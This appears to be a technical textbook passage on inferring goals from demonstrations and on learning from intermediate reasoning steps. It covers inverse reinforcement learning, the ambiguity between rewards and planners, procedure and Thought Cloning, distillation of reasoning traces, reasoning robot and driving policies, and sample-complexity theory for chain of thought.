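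The student's lunch shows why this matters. Suppose turning left at the door takes him through a courtyard to a food truck worth 10 to him, and turning right takes him to one worth 8. Reward A counts only the food. Reward B also subtracts 5 for turning left and adds 5 for leaving the courtyard. With γ = 1, going left is worth 10 under both, so both predict that he usually goes left. Then builders replace the courtyard with a direct path. Going left is still worth 10 under A, but it is worth only 5 under B because he no longer gets the 5 for leaving the courtyard. A program that plans with B therefore turns right.

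*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that one reward always fits the expert's behaviour: the logarithm of the expert's own policy, r(o, a) = log π_E(a | o). The theory assumes a planner with β = 1 that values a situation at log Σ_a exp Q(o, a). With this reward, Q is log π_E. The probabilities add up to 1, so every situation has a value of log 1 = 0. Future values therefore don't affect the planner's choices, and it reproduces the expert's probabilities. This reward is a clone of the expert's policy, so it fits the recordings perfectly without revealing any goal.

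Watching the student both before and after the building work would separate A from B. More generally, according to earlier results, demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can settle the ambiguity. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) build on these results in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They compared several methods on small artificial tasks with 20 situations and five actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations and then faced 1,000 new environments with the same reward but different effects of actions. The figures are the largest shortfall from the expert, times 100, for two sets of ten training environments. The environments in one set all differed from each other to a similar degree, while some in the other set were much more alike than others.

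| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inferred reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Imitation, varied environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Inferred reward, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred reward, most informative environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |

Inferring the reward did worse than cloning when there was only one training environment. It did best when the demonstrations came from several environments and the program chose which ones to ask for. In the evenly varied set, most of the improvement over plain cloning came from the variety, since an imitator with no model of the reward cut the error from 15.05 to 4.91.

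The comparison also favours the inferred rewards in two ways. The expert was built as a softmax planner with a known β, so the central assumption was true. The programs with an inferred reward also made a new plan for each test environment, which requires knowing how that environment works, while the imitators had to use one policy everywhere.

In another test, the program often requested a demonstration in a maze where the expert could not reach any goal. If the expert wanders evenly through such a maze, that shows that none of the reachable squares is worth more than the others.

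### Goals or mistakes

Villin and colleagues knew how their expert planned. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what we can infer without that knowledge. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a planner that includes all the person's biases and turns any reward function into a policy. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Even someone who knows π perfectly can't rule out any reward function, because for every R, some planner turns R into π.

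These are some of the pairs that fit everything the nurse does:

- She wants her patients to recover, and plans fairly well for it.

- She wants them to get worse, and plans so badly that she keeps helping them.

- She wants nothing at all, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

- She wants only to perform the very action she performs in each situation, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

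Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the absurd ones, because they are among the simplest. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The malicious nurse is about as simple as the kind one, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner. Describing either of the last two pairs takes little more than describing the policy. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because running the pair's planner on its reward gives the policy.

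A realistic account of the nurse should be longer, since it must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann support this step with informal arguments and call it a conjecture. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one any chosen pair could have the shortest description.

Observing the nurse in more hospitals doesn't necessarily help here, although it does with potential shaping. The resulting mistakes could also be large. If a program acts for someone whose reward could be anything, then whatever it does, there is a reward for which its shortfall is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

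Much of this ambiguity is harmless to someone who wants only a copy, because all four pairs give the same decisions. The nurse who wants nothing is just a clone described in terms of goals. The ambiguity matters when an engineer wants to remove the nurse's mistakes, or to pursue her goals where her policy is unknown. For example, the counting nurse told the woman on beta-blockers to wait. A program that shares the nurse's goals should send the woman in if the nurse didn't realise that the woman might be bleeding, but not if the nurse cares less about riders who fall off horses.

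People make such judgements about each other all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they could not have learned from observation alone, which they call *normative assumptions*. For example, we might assume that the nurse is usually better than chance at getting what she wants, which rules out the malicious nurse. We would also need to assume that she cares about what happens to her patients, not just about her own movements, which rules out the last pair on the list.

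Another proposal treats biases as the best use of a limited brain, so a theory of efficient thinking would supply the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone could do this in practice, and object that it assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for.

The engineer could also ask the nurse whether she made a mistake. Her answer is another action, so in principle the theorem applies to it too. But it is fairly safe to assume that she is trying to tell the truth, and much safer than guessing her motives from the triage records alone.

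### Planners that look only a little way ahead

A slightly wrong planner is a more common problem than an absurd one. Suppose the nurse values keeping a bed free at 1 and a patient's collapse at −5. One illness leads to collapse after three hours, but she thinks only one hour ahead. She sees a gain of 1 from "wait" and no harm, so with β = 1 she makes 73% of these patients wait.

Suppose that an observer knows how much the nurse values a free bed but assumes that she plans for the whole night. To explain why she makes 73% of patients wait, the observer must conclude that she does not care whether they collapse. More records of the same illness make the observer more certain of this. Then patients arrive with a faster illness, which leads to collapse within the hour. This time the nurse foresees the collapse and sends 98% of them straight in, but the observer's model still predicts that she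 will make 73% wait.

The remedy is to infer the planner's limits along with the goals. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that did this for short-sighted planning and for a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and work by Andreas Hula and colleagues that estimated how many steps ahead people think in simple economic games. In the nurse's case, someone could infer her one-hour limit from records of both illnesses, but only by assuming that a collapse matters as much to her in three hours as in one. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) applies the idea to robots that learn a task from a few demonstrations. It represents the demonstrator's intention as a short program and allows for imperfect planning in the order of the steps and in the movements.

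*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly how a person's policy may differ from three common models, including the softmax planner, before the inferred reward becomes wrong. The reward's ambiguity also depends on the planner. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers people whose preferences shift as a reward gets closer. Some foresee that they will change their minds and others don't, and each kind of planner has its own version of potential shaping. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) argues that some error in the model is unavoidable because no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate.

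### Goals against scripts

Inverse planning is also slow, because the program has to make a plan for every candidate goal and belief. Recent systems use language models to narrow the search. *AutoToM* (2025) proposes a set of mental variables for each case, adjusts it as needed, and runs the Bayesian calculation.

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, compared this system with cloning and with their own method, ROTE, which does not try to infer goals or beliefs. In ROTE, a language model reads a short record of someone's behaviour and writes many small Python programs that might have produced it, such as "patrol the grid anticlockwise". ROTE then weights each program, assuming that the person does what the program predicts with probability 1 − ε and favouring shorter programs.

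In a simple grid world, ROTE predicted the actions of both scripted agents and human players better than AutoToM or a behavioural clone trained on 900 recordings. It was about as accurate as people who tried to predict the same players. Jha and colleagues then had each method watch a scripted agent for 20 steps and predict its next ten actions in a different layout. ROTE again did best, although it was less accurate than in the original layout. It also did best in a household simulator, where the methods predicted which tool a language-model agent would use next.

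The grid world suited ROTE because the scripted agents were running short programs and the human players were acting out the same ten scripts. AutoToM also had to rely on fairly small language models. Even so, the results show that a model can transfer to new conditions without representing any goals if the behaviour follows a simple rule. But when players were pursuing a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, people predicted their actions much better than ROTE did.

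The two triage nurses differ in the same way. A short program could describe the counting nurse's method exactly, and would correctly predict that she makes the woman on beta-blockers wait. A model in which she aims to prevent collapse and knows about beta-blockers would get that decision wrong. For the forecasting nurse, only the model that includes this goal and knowledge would make the correct prediction.

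## Training on the expert's intermediate steps

An engineer who has only the forecasting nurse's decisions must guess at her goals and knowledge, and several guesses may fit those decisions. Suppose she had also written a note explaining each decision, such as "takes beta-blockers, so ignore the pulse; fell from a horse; could be bleeding inside". The engineer could then train a program to write such a note before making each decision. This method requires a record of the nurse's reasoning for each decision, but no theory of how people plan.

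### The new target

For one observation o and action a, ordinary cloning maximises

log p(a | o).

If the record also contains intermediate steps x₁ to x_L, the program can learn to predict the steps and the action together. The log-probability of the whole sequence splits into one term for each item:

log p(x₁ | o) + log p(x₂ | x₁, o) + … + log p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1}, o) + log p(a | x₁, …, x_L, o).

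When the program is in use, it produces the steps itself. It produces x₁ from the observation, then x₂ from the observation and its own x₁, and so on. It then chooses an action given everything it has produced.

Suppose that, for the woman who fell from the horse, a trained program notes the beta-blockers with probability 0.8 and then sends her in with probability 0.95. If it misses them, it relies on her pulse and sends her in with probability 0.1. Viewed only through its inputs and decisions, the program is an ordinary policy that sends her in with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78.

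This is still cloning, but the program now copies the expert's steps as well as the decisions. The objective rewards the program for writing what the expert wrote, whether or not it was sound, and does not force the last term to depend on the steps. But the steps can change which policy the program learns from the same patients. The two nurses' records would now differ, because one nurse would have written down a count and the other a forecast. Each step also rules out some candidate policies, so in principle a learner may need fewer recordings.

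### Copying a search

*Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (Yang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) applies training on intermediate steps to experts that are programs. Many demonstrations in robotics and games come from a planning or search program, which does a lot of computation before it outputs a move. *Procedure cloning* trains a network to reproduce those computations, which ordinary cloning discards.

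Their simplest task is a maze. The expert uses breadth-first search, which spreads out from the current square one step at a time until it reaches the goal, then traces the route back to find the best first move. The search keeps a grid that marks the squares it has visited, the move that reached each one, and the squares on the route back. Yang and colleagues saved every version of this grid and trained a network to turn each version into the next. In a new maze, the network repeatedly updates its own grid until the traced route reaches the current square, then makes the move marked there.

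The models were trained on between 5 and 40 mazes and tested on ten new ones. On the larger 32-by-32 mazes, a plain clone nearly always reached the goal in the layouts it had trained on but never in a new one. Procedure cloning had a 100% success rate on new mazes. The other baselines were a clone trained on shifted and zoomed copies of the images, and a clone that also learned to predict the search grid but didn't use the prediction to choose its move. Both did better than the plain clone in the smaller mazes but not in the larger ones.

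The clone with the side task got the same kind of information during training, so that information alone does not explain the difference. Procedure cloning also does a long computation before each move, and finding a route through a large maze requires such a computation.

Yang and colleagues tried three harder settings:

- A simulated four-legged robot had to walk through new mazes. The network copied the search that chose the next point to walk to, and a separate learned policy moved the legs. Procedure cloning again did consistently better than the baselines.

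- Two robot arms had to sweep a pile of particles into two bowls. The recorded step was the position the expert was aiming for, either the centre of the pile or a bowl. With 1,000 demonstrations, 83.9% of the particles ended up in the bowls, compared with 78.2% for the best earlier method. Both figures come from the best moment in training.

- In five simplified Atari games, the expert searched possible futures using a copy of the game. The network learned to predict a picture of the future the expert was aiming for, and then the moves leading there in reverse order. It scored highest in every game, including versions with random disturbances in which the expert's own search did badly.

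These tasks suit the method unusually well because the recorded steps actually determined the action, and the program that produced them could save them exactly. Yang and colleagues still had to decide how to represent each search, which they say may take trial and error in a new field. Predicting all the steps also takes more computation than predicting only the move.

### Thought Cloning

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, used steps written in English. Their network has two parts. The upper part reads the task, what the agent has seen so far and its earlier thoughts, and writes a new thought. The lower part reads the task, the observations and the new thought, and chooses an action. For a trace of T decisions, training maximises

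Σ_t [ α log p(thought_t | task, o₁…o_t, thought₁…thought_{t−1}) + log p(a_t | task, o₁…o_t, thought_t) ].

The number α, which they set to 2, controls how much the thoughts count relative to the actions.

The agent moves around a grid of nine rooms connected by doors, some of them locked. It sees only the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it, and it cannot see through walls or closed doors. One task, which can take hundreds of moves, is to put a key next to the blue ball and pick up the green key.

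The thoughts in Hu and Clune's experiment came from a program, not from people, although the paper's subtitle refers to imitating human thinking. The grid world comes with a hand-written program that can solve any level, and Hu and Clune used fixed rules to translate its internal state into English thoughts such as "open red door to explore". They generated a million episodes and added occasional random thoughts and actions to imitate the untidiness of real recordings.

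| Training | Levels solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 91.2 |
| Plain cloning, twice the episodes | 91.4 |
| Plain cloning, larger network | 91.9 |
| Plain cloning, larger network and twice the episodes | 92.7 |
| Thought Cloning network, without training on thoughts | 65.5 |
| Thought Cloning | 96.2 |

The gap between 65.5% without the thoughts and 96.2% with them exaggerates their value. Without them, the two-part network did much worse than a plain clone, which succeeded 92.7% of the time, so it was evidently a poor design for learning from actions alone. The plain clone is a fairer baseline, and Thought Cloning failed about half as often, 3.8% of the time compared with 7.3%.

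The advantage grew on harder levels. Levels in the training data took 84 moves on average, and Hu and Clune tested the agents on harder ones, some of which took 425 moves or more, and on tasks with more parts. Thought Cloning did better at every difficulty they tested, and also after further training on the harder levels. When they replaced the agent's thoughts with those of the solving program, the agent succeeded almost every time, even on the hardest levels, so its remaining failures came mainly from bad thoughts rather than poor execution.

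An early version of the agent also shows that thoughts can suffer from distribution shift, just as actions can. During training, the lower part always received the correct thought from the recording. In tests it received the agent's own thoughts, and after a wrong one the agent could get stuck. In one level, the agent generated a wrong thought at move 53, to pick up a blue box, and it was still trying at move 2,880. The recordings contained no recoveries from wrong thoughts, much as the pilots' recordings contained few recoveries from drifting off course. Switching abruptly to the agent's own thoughts partway through training led to nonsense such as "pickup door door". A gradual switch solved the problem.

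### Reasoning written by a stronger model

Most of the written reasoning that models learn from now comes from other language models. A large *teacher* model writes out its reasoning and answers to a set of questions, and a smaller *student* model trains on them. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) lists several public collections made this way, including s1K and OpenThoughts. The student is usually trained with the joint objective above, the log-probability of the reasoning and the answer given the question.

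In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) tested what the reasoning adds. They had one teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answer every question twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off, then trained students of five sizes on one set of answers or the other. The table gives average scores for three of those sizes, with size in billions of parameters (B). In each cell, the first figure is for training on answers alone and the second is for training on reasoning and answers.

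| Training questions | Test | 0.5B | 3B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Maths, open-ended | 17.7 → 22.4 | 39.9 → 55.4 | 53.6 → 74.7 |
| General | General, multiple choice | 49.6 → 43.5 | 72.0 → 75.6 | 82.3 → 90.4 |
| Maths | Maths, open-ended | 14.5 → 9.2 | 45.5 → 57.5 | 66.3 → 81.3 |
| Maths | General, open-ended | 31.8 → 8.2 | 59.8 → 48.6 | 70.8 → 69.2 |

Reasoning helped the larger students a great deal in mathematics. It made the smallest student worse in three of these four rows, and training on mathematical reasoning lowered open-ended general scores at every size. Boizard and colleagues treat the format of the training text as the only variable, but the teacher may also answer more accurately when it reasons first, in which case some of the gain comes from better answers.

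The reasoning was also 5 to 20 times as long as a plain answer, so both training and use take more computation. For the same amount of training computation, a larger student trained on answers alone did at least as well at every size tested. For example, on general multiple-choice questions, a 7B student trained on answers matched a 3B student trained on reasoning and took a fifth of the training computation. The gap narrowed as models grew, and on open-ended questions training on reasoning became competitive from 7B upwards. Students that trained mostly on answers and finished with 25% to 50% reasoning kept most of the benefit.

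*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) reports a similar comparison on questions with conflicting evidence, where a model must sometimes refuse to answer. Two models, with 7B and 8B parameters, were each trained on nearly the same examples with and without reasoning. With reasoning, answer quality was 17 and 12 percentage points higher. The share of refusals that were justified was 20 and 19 points higher, so the models apparently learned something from the reasoning about when to refuse that they had not learned from the answers alone. The versions with reasoning were trained on 3% to 6% more source examples, which is probably too few to explain gains this large.

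Reasoning from a stronger model is not always better training data. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model learned more from reasoning it had generated itself than from that of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The paper attributes this to differences in notation, level of abstraction and step size, which mean the student has to learn a new style and a new skill at once. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) reports that the effect depends on the student's size. When the teacher's text is very unlike their own, small students often fail to learn from it and their output becomes shallow or repetitive, while larger students can shift towards the teacher's style.

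*TraceForge* (2026) tested the effect of reasoning style by having two programs write reasoning for the same coding answers from GPT-6.1-SOL. Students trained on one version scored 59% and 60% on two programming tests, while those trained on the other scored 4% and 7%. Scores that low suggest the second version damaged the students rather than just teaching them less. In a milder comparison, replacing a teacher's own reasoning with reasoning in the style of the student's model family raised scores by 4 and 7 points.

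If rewriting the reasoning in the student's style improves the scores, the best training text may not be the text that best records how the teacher reached its answers. That should worry an engineer who wants to copy a particular expert. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a more extreme case, in which students learned more from reasoning that a model had paraphrased than from reasoning that people had constructed, even when the paraphrases contained errors. It also cites evidence that scrambling the order of the steps does more harm than corrupting their content.

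*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that training on reasoning improved models' reasoning but made them slightly, though consistently, worse at following instructions. But *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes how models that already reason in writing can stop doing so after further training on answers alone.

### Robots and cars that write before they act

A robot or car has to act while the world keeps moving, so the time it spends writing out its reasoning matters. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a driving policy that reads camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short reason for its next manoeuvre, and then predicts the car's path over about the next six seconds. Its first round of training on written reasons maximises the joint log-probability of the reason and the path.

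The test on recorded drives compares the path the human driver took with the closest of six predicted paths. On difficult scenes, a model trained on paths alone was off by 0.994 metres on average, and the same model trained with reasons was off by 0.868 metres. A third version, which named the basic manoeuvres but gave no reasons, was off by 0.928 metres. About half of the improvement came from putting the manoeuvre into words, and the rest from the reasons. On ordinary scenes, the error fell only from 0.834 to 0.794 metres. In simulated driving, the full system left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that only predicted paths. It responded within 99 milliseconds in a real car.

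Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *DeepThinkVLA* that written reasoning can also make a robot perform worse. They started with a policy that produced movements one token at a time, like a language model, and trained it to write its reasoning first. Its success rate on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks, fell from 85.5% to 81.3%, and it took four times as long to respond. They then built a version that still writes its reasoning token by token but produces all the numbers for a movement at once. After further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards completed tasks, this version succeeded 97.0% of the time, compared with 93.8% for the same design with the same reward training but no reasoning.

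In one test, imitated reasoning did not help the robot cope with changed conditions. After a change to how the arm's joints behaved, the success rate of the policy that had only imitated reasoning fell by 32.0 points, compared with 31.6 for an older policy with no reasoning. Reinforcement learning reduced the drop to 24.4 points, but it uses information about results, which cloning leaves out.

The delay comes mostly from writing. In *CoTinyVLA* (2026), a robot policy with only 0.9 billion parameters spent more time writing a few dozen tokens than on anything else, including processing 16 images. *In-Context VLA* (2026) measured 73 milliseconds per decision, or 13.6 decisions a second, for a policy with no reasoning. Its own system, which receives written evidence as input instead of writing it, made 12.8 decisions a second, about 4.6 times as many as a policy that writes out its reasoning.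 *DualCoT-VLA* (2026) keeps the reasoning but produces it in parallel, responding in 83.2 milliseconds.

A model can also learn from the reasoning without writing it out before acting. In *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025) trained robot policies that can either write their thoughts or go straight to the action. In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this idea by training the same design in three ways: without reasoning, with reasoning that the part choosing the movements reads first, and with reasoning that the model learns to write but that this part never sees. The table gives the score in per cent and the delay before each action.

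| Test | No reasoning | Reads reasoning first | Reasoning as a training target only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus (altered robot tasks) | 67.6, 147 ms | 73.5, 495 ms | 72.9, 147 ms |
| Simulated driving | 46.4, 127 ms | 52.3, 269 ms | 52.5, 127 ms |
| RoboMME (counting tasks) | 79.0, 127 ms | 86.7, 220 ms | 89.5, 127 ms |

On the first two tests, the third policy writes nothing when it acts, yet it gains as much as the policy that reads its reasoning. Learning to write the reasoning seems to make the network represent the scene in a way that also helps it choose movements. On the unaltered LIBERO tasks, all three policies scored about 98%, so there was little room to improve.

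This differs from the maze results, where predicting the search as a side task was not enough. As Lu and colleagues point out, a policy generates its reasoning from the same input it would otherwise act on, so generating it can add computation but not information. Solving a large maze requires that extra computation, while their robot tasks apparently don't.

Written steps can also serve as a memory, and then the policy does have to write them. In the counting tasks, both reasoning policies keep a list of what they have done so far, and the third policy adds to its list while the robot is moving. On a separate task, pressing a button a given number of times, the policy without reasoning or a list succeeded 7.7% of the time, and the other two 73.3% and 74.3%. Most of that gain must come from the list.

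### Where the steps come from

Search programs supplied the steps for procedure cloning, a level-solving program supplied them for Thought Cloning, and language models wrote the reasoning for the student models. None of these experiments used a record that a human expert made while deciding.

Hu and Clune hoped that online video would eventually provide human records. There are millions of hours of video in which people talk while doing things, such as playing Minecraft, and software can match their words to their actions. Some of the talk is useless, such as requests to subscribe, but Hu and Clune expected filtering or the sheer amount of data to solve that problem. Omissions are harder to fix because filtering can't add what people left unsaid, and the surgeons filmed while teaching didn't mention most of their decisions.

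For robots and cars, researchers usually add the reasoning after the recordings are made. Yin and colleagues started from recordings that contained only images, instructions and movements. They picked out moments when the gripper opened or closed and had a large commercial model write reasoning for those moments. A smaller model, trained on those examples, wrote the reasoning for the moments in between. The OpenCUA project added reasoning to recordings of people's clicks and keystrokes in much the same way.

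The person or program that adds reasoning this way already knows the decision. Take the 100 patients who look identical on the triage form, 70 of whom the nurse sent straight in. A writer who sees the form and the decision might put "looks unwell" for the 70 and "looks stable" for the other 30. A program trained on these notes will write "looks unwell" for about 70% of such patients and then send them in. It makes the same decisions as a plain clone, but gives a reason for each. The nurse's own notes, written before the action, would come from p(x | o), while the writer's come from p(x | o, a). The writer's note reveals the decision, so predicting the note is at least as hard as predicting the decision.

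The result is worse if the nurse relied on something the form leaves out. In the coin game, someone who hears the expert say "heads" can reasonably add "the coin shows heads" to the record. A clone trained on that record will generate a claim about which side is up without any information about the coin, and the claim will be wrong half the time.

*Alpamayo-R1* addresses a version of this problem in its training data. In earlier driving datasets, whoever wrote the reasons had often watched the whole clip, so a reason could mention something that happened only after the driver acted. Other reasons, such as sunny weather or a need to be cautious, were too vague to explain the decision. *Alpamayo-R1* marks the moment of decision, typically half a second before the car begins to slow down or change course. A reason can cite only what was visible in the two seconds before that moment, and must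 support one manoeuvre from a fixed list. This keeps later events out of the reasons, but the labelled manoeuvre is still the one the car went on to make, so the labeller is explaining a decision they already know.

Such reasons can still improve a policy. If a labeller writes that the car slowed for a pedestrian at the kerb, the network has to learn to recognise pedestrians at kerbs, and it may then drive better. The gains in driving and robotics probably come about this way. They show that the text contains useful information about the task, but not that it records the driver's reasoning, because a driver who slowed out of habit would receive the same label as one who saw the pedestrian.

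A hospital that wanted the forecasting nurse's own intermediate steps would have to collect them before she chose "now" or "wait", perhaps by having her dictate what she suspects as each patient arrives. Dictating would take her time with every patient, and she might have nothing to dictate for cases she recognises at a glance.

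## How much data the intermediate steps save

A hospital that asks the nurse for a note on every patient would want to know how many fewer patients it could record. Suppose the nurse follows one of two rules, counting warning signs or forecasting the next hour, and the rules disagree about 5% of patients. If patients arrive at random, the probability that the rules agree on all of the first n patients is 0.95ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at n = 59, so an engineer who sees only the nurse's decisions needs 59 patients for at least a 95% chance of telling the rules apart.

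Suppose the nurse also ticks the sign that mattered most for each patient. The two rules would lead to different ticks for half of all patients, including the 5%. The probability that n patients show no difference is then 0.5ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 5.

### CoT information

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, turned this comparison into a general measure. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, meaning the recorded intermediate steps. For two candidate rules h₁ and h₂, the measure is

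I(h₁, h₂) = −log P(h₁ and h₂ give the same steps and the same answer),

where P is the probability over random cases and the logarithm is natural. For the two nurses, it is −log 0.95, or about 0.05, with decisions alone and −log 0.5, or about 0.69, with the ticks. One decision with a tick is worth about 13.5 without.

An engineer usually has far more than two candidates to choose from. Take all the candidates whose final answers differ from the expert's in more than a fraction ε of cases. The CoT information at that error level, I(ε), is the smallest value of I between the expert's rule and any of them, so it depends on whichever bad candidate is hardest to tell from the expert. The counting argument behind the horizon-free guarantee for cloning applies here too. If there are |H| candidates in all, then to keep the probability that any bad one fits every recording below δ, the engineer needs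 no more than

m = (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

cases. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the top line is 16.8. The formula gives 328 cases if I(ε) is 0.05, as it is for decisions alone, and 25 if the ticks raise it to 0.69. For an infinite set of candidates, a measure of the set's complexity, d, takes the place of log |H|, so apart from logarithmic factors the sample needed scales as d/I(ε).

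Altabaa and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of cases needed, which shows that no method can avoid the dependence on I(ε). With fewer than log(1/δ)/I(ε) cases, there is a probability of at least δ that some candidate with an error of ε or more still fits all the data.

How much data a note saves depends on what it contains. If the nurse always wrote "patient assessed", I(ε) would be no higher than with decisions alone. If she always wrote out her complete rule, I(ε) would be infinite and one patient would be enough. I(ε) is never less than ε, so the steps cannot make learning harder by this measure, provided that one of the candidates produced both the steps and the answers.

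The hospital can also combine a few new notes with old records that have none. In the example with a million candidates, 200 old records contribute 200 × 0.05, or about 10, towards the 16.8, and ten patients with ticks supply the rest.

Altabaa and colleagues tested the formula by simulating two kinds of artificial rule. The first was a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a few internal states as it reads a string of symbols, then accepts or rejects the string. The recorded steps were the states it visited. For strings of ten symbols, the formula predicted that seeing the states would cut the sample needed for a perfect copy by a factor of about 600, and the observed reduction was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. The second rule repeatedly calculated a new bit from a weighted sum of the last eight bits, and its answer was the sixteenth new bit. The predicted reduction was about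 6-fold, and the observed one was roughly 5-fold.

The automaton's states are so informative because they reveal an entry in the table that governs its moves for every symbol it reads, while the final answer is only a yes or a no. The saving in data was larger for longer strings. Most of it came from the first few states, so a partial record may be nearly as useful as a complete one.

The simulated learner chose at random among the rules that fitted all the data, and the true rule was always on the list. The simulations therefore support the formula, but they don't show whether a hospital nurse's notes would be worth one, six or 600 decisions recorded without notes.

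### One rule applied many times

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) examines how the saving depends on the length of the reasoning. In its model, a rule reads the text so far and produces the next token. The program adds that token to the text and applies the same rule again until it has produced T tokens, the last of which is the answer. T here counts the steps towards one answer, not the decisions in an episode.

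Their results use the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases to which a set of yes-or-no rules can give every possible combination of answers. For example, rules of the form "send the patient in if the pulse is above some limit" have a VC dimension of 1. One patient can get either answer, depending on the limit, but with two patients, there is no limit for which the one with the slower pulse goes in and the other waits.

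If the step rules have VC dimension d and tokens are bits, the sample needed grows at most like d log T when the learner sees the steps, and at most like dT when it sees only answers. The bounds differ because hiding the steps increases the number of situations in which the learner has to consider what the step rule might do. Rules of VC dimension d can produce at most about Nᵈ patterns of output on N situations, and the sample needed grows with the logarithm of that number, d log N. When the steps are shown, m recordings contain mT situations, and log(mT) grows only like log T. When they are hidden, the text between each question and its answer could be any of about 2ᵀ strings, so log N grows like T.

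In some cases the linear growth is unavoidable. Joshi and colleagues constructed sets of rules for which any learner with fewer than dT/2 answers can, with probability 0.8, be wrong at least a quarter of the time. But if the number of possible step rules is finite, a number of examples on the order of its logarithm is enough, whether or not they include the steps, and however large T is.

In April 2026, Hanneke and colleagues nearly settled how the required sample size depends on T. They proved that when the learner sees the intermediate steps, the sample size does not depend on T, as long as the VC dimension is finite. When the learner sees only final answers, it can grow with T at essentially any rate from constant to linear.

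One of their constructions shows where the growth comes from. Each step rule contains a secret endless string of bits. Given the beginning of that string, the rule returns the next bit, and otherwise it returns 0. These rules have a VC dimension of only 1. The questions can be 0, 00, 000 and so on, up to a string of T zeros. If the secret string starts with T zeros, the answers after T steps are its bits at positions T + 1 to 2T, which could be anything. The T-step answers therefore have a VC dimension of T, and the learner needs a number of examples proportional to T. To get slower growth, Hanneke and colleagues restrict where the secret string may contain a 1. If the permitted positions are 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, or the same pattern shifted along, the number of examples needed grows like √T.

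An earlier bound for learning with intermediate steps contained an extra factor that can be exponentially larger than d. In July, Li (2026) removed this factor in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* and showed that learning to reproduce an entire trace needs no more examples, up to a constant, than learning a single step. The method is impractical because it builds an enormous graph for every new question.

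In November, *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) introduced a practical method that trains several copies of a program on random resamples of the recordings and has them vote on each token. A single program that fits all the recordings can need a sample larger by a factor of log T, because it has to get every step of a new trace right. The copies tend to make mistakes at different steps, so most of them are usually right at any given step. When the tokens are bits, voting achieves the best possible rate. With δ = 0.05, it takes 16 copies for traces of 1,000 steps and 26 for traces of a million.

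All of these results rely on the same rule applying at every step. If each step had its own rule, the learner would have to learn T rules, and the number of examples needed would grow with T even if the learner saw every step. This growth matters little for a triage note, which might have five steps, but much more for a proof with thousands.

### Enough data but too much computation

A learner with enough data to identify a rule may still be unable to find it. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with step rules that add up the last d bits with fixed weights and return 1 if the total reaches a threshold. There are at most about 2 to the power of d² such rules, up to a constant in the exponent, so a number of answers proportional to d² is enough to identify a good one, however long the reasoning is.

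If the steps are visible, finding the rule is also easy. Each recorded bit shows whether a weighted sum reached the threshold, so it gives a linear inequality in the unknown weights. Linear programming can solve all these inequalities together in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

With only the answers, the learner doesn't know which bits went into each sum. Assuming that certain circuits are hard to learn, Joshi and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can then be relied on to beat guessing by any fixed margin. That assumption follows from standard ones in cryptography, such as the difficulty of inverting RSA encryption. The proof works because applying these simple step rules many times can imitate the circuits. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that every problem with hidden steps is intractable. But it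 means the steps can be indispensable even when they hardly reduce the number of examples needed.

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) study reinforcement learning, where the feedback is a score for the final outcome or for every step. They prove that if the data cover enough of the possible situations, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to polynomial factors in the horizon T. This is compatible with the work on sample size, because those polynomial factors can include the factor of T that Hanneke and colleagues show the steps can remove. Jia and colleagues suspect that any gap seen in practice comes from the algorithms and not from a lack of information, which fits the distinction between data and computation.

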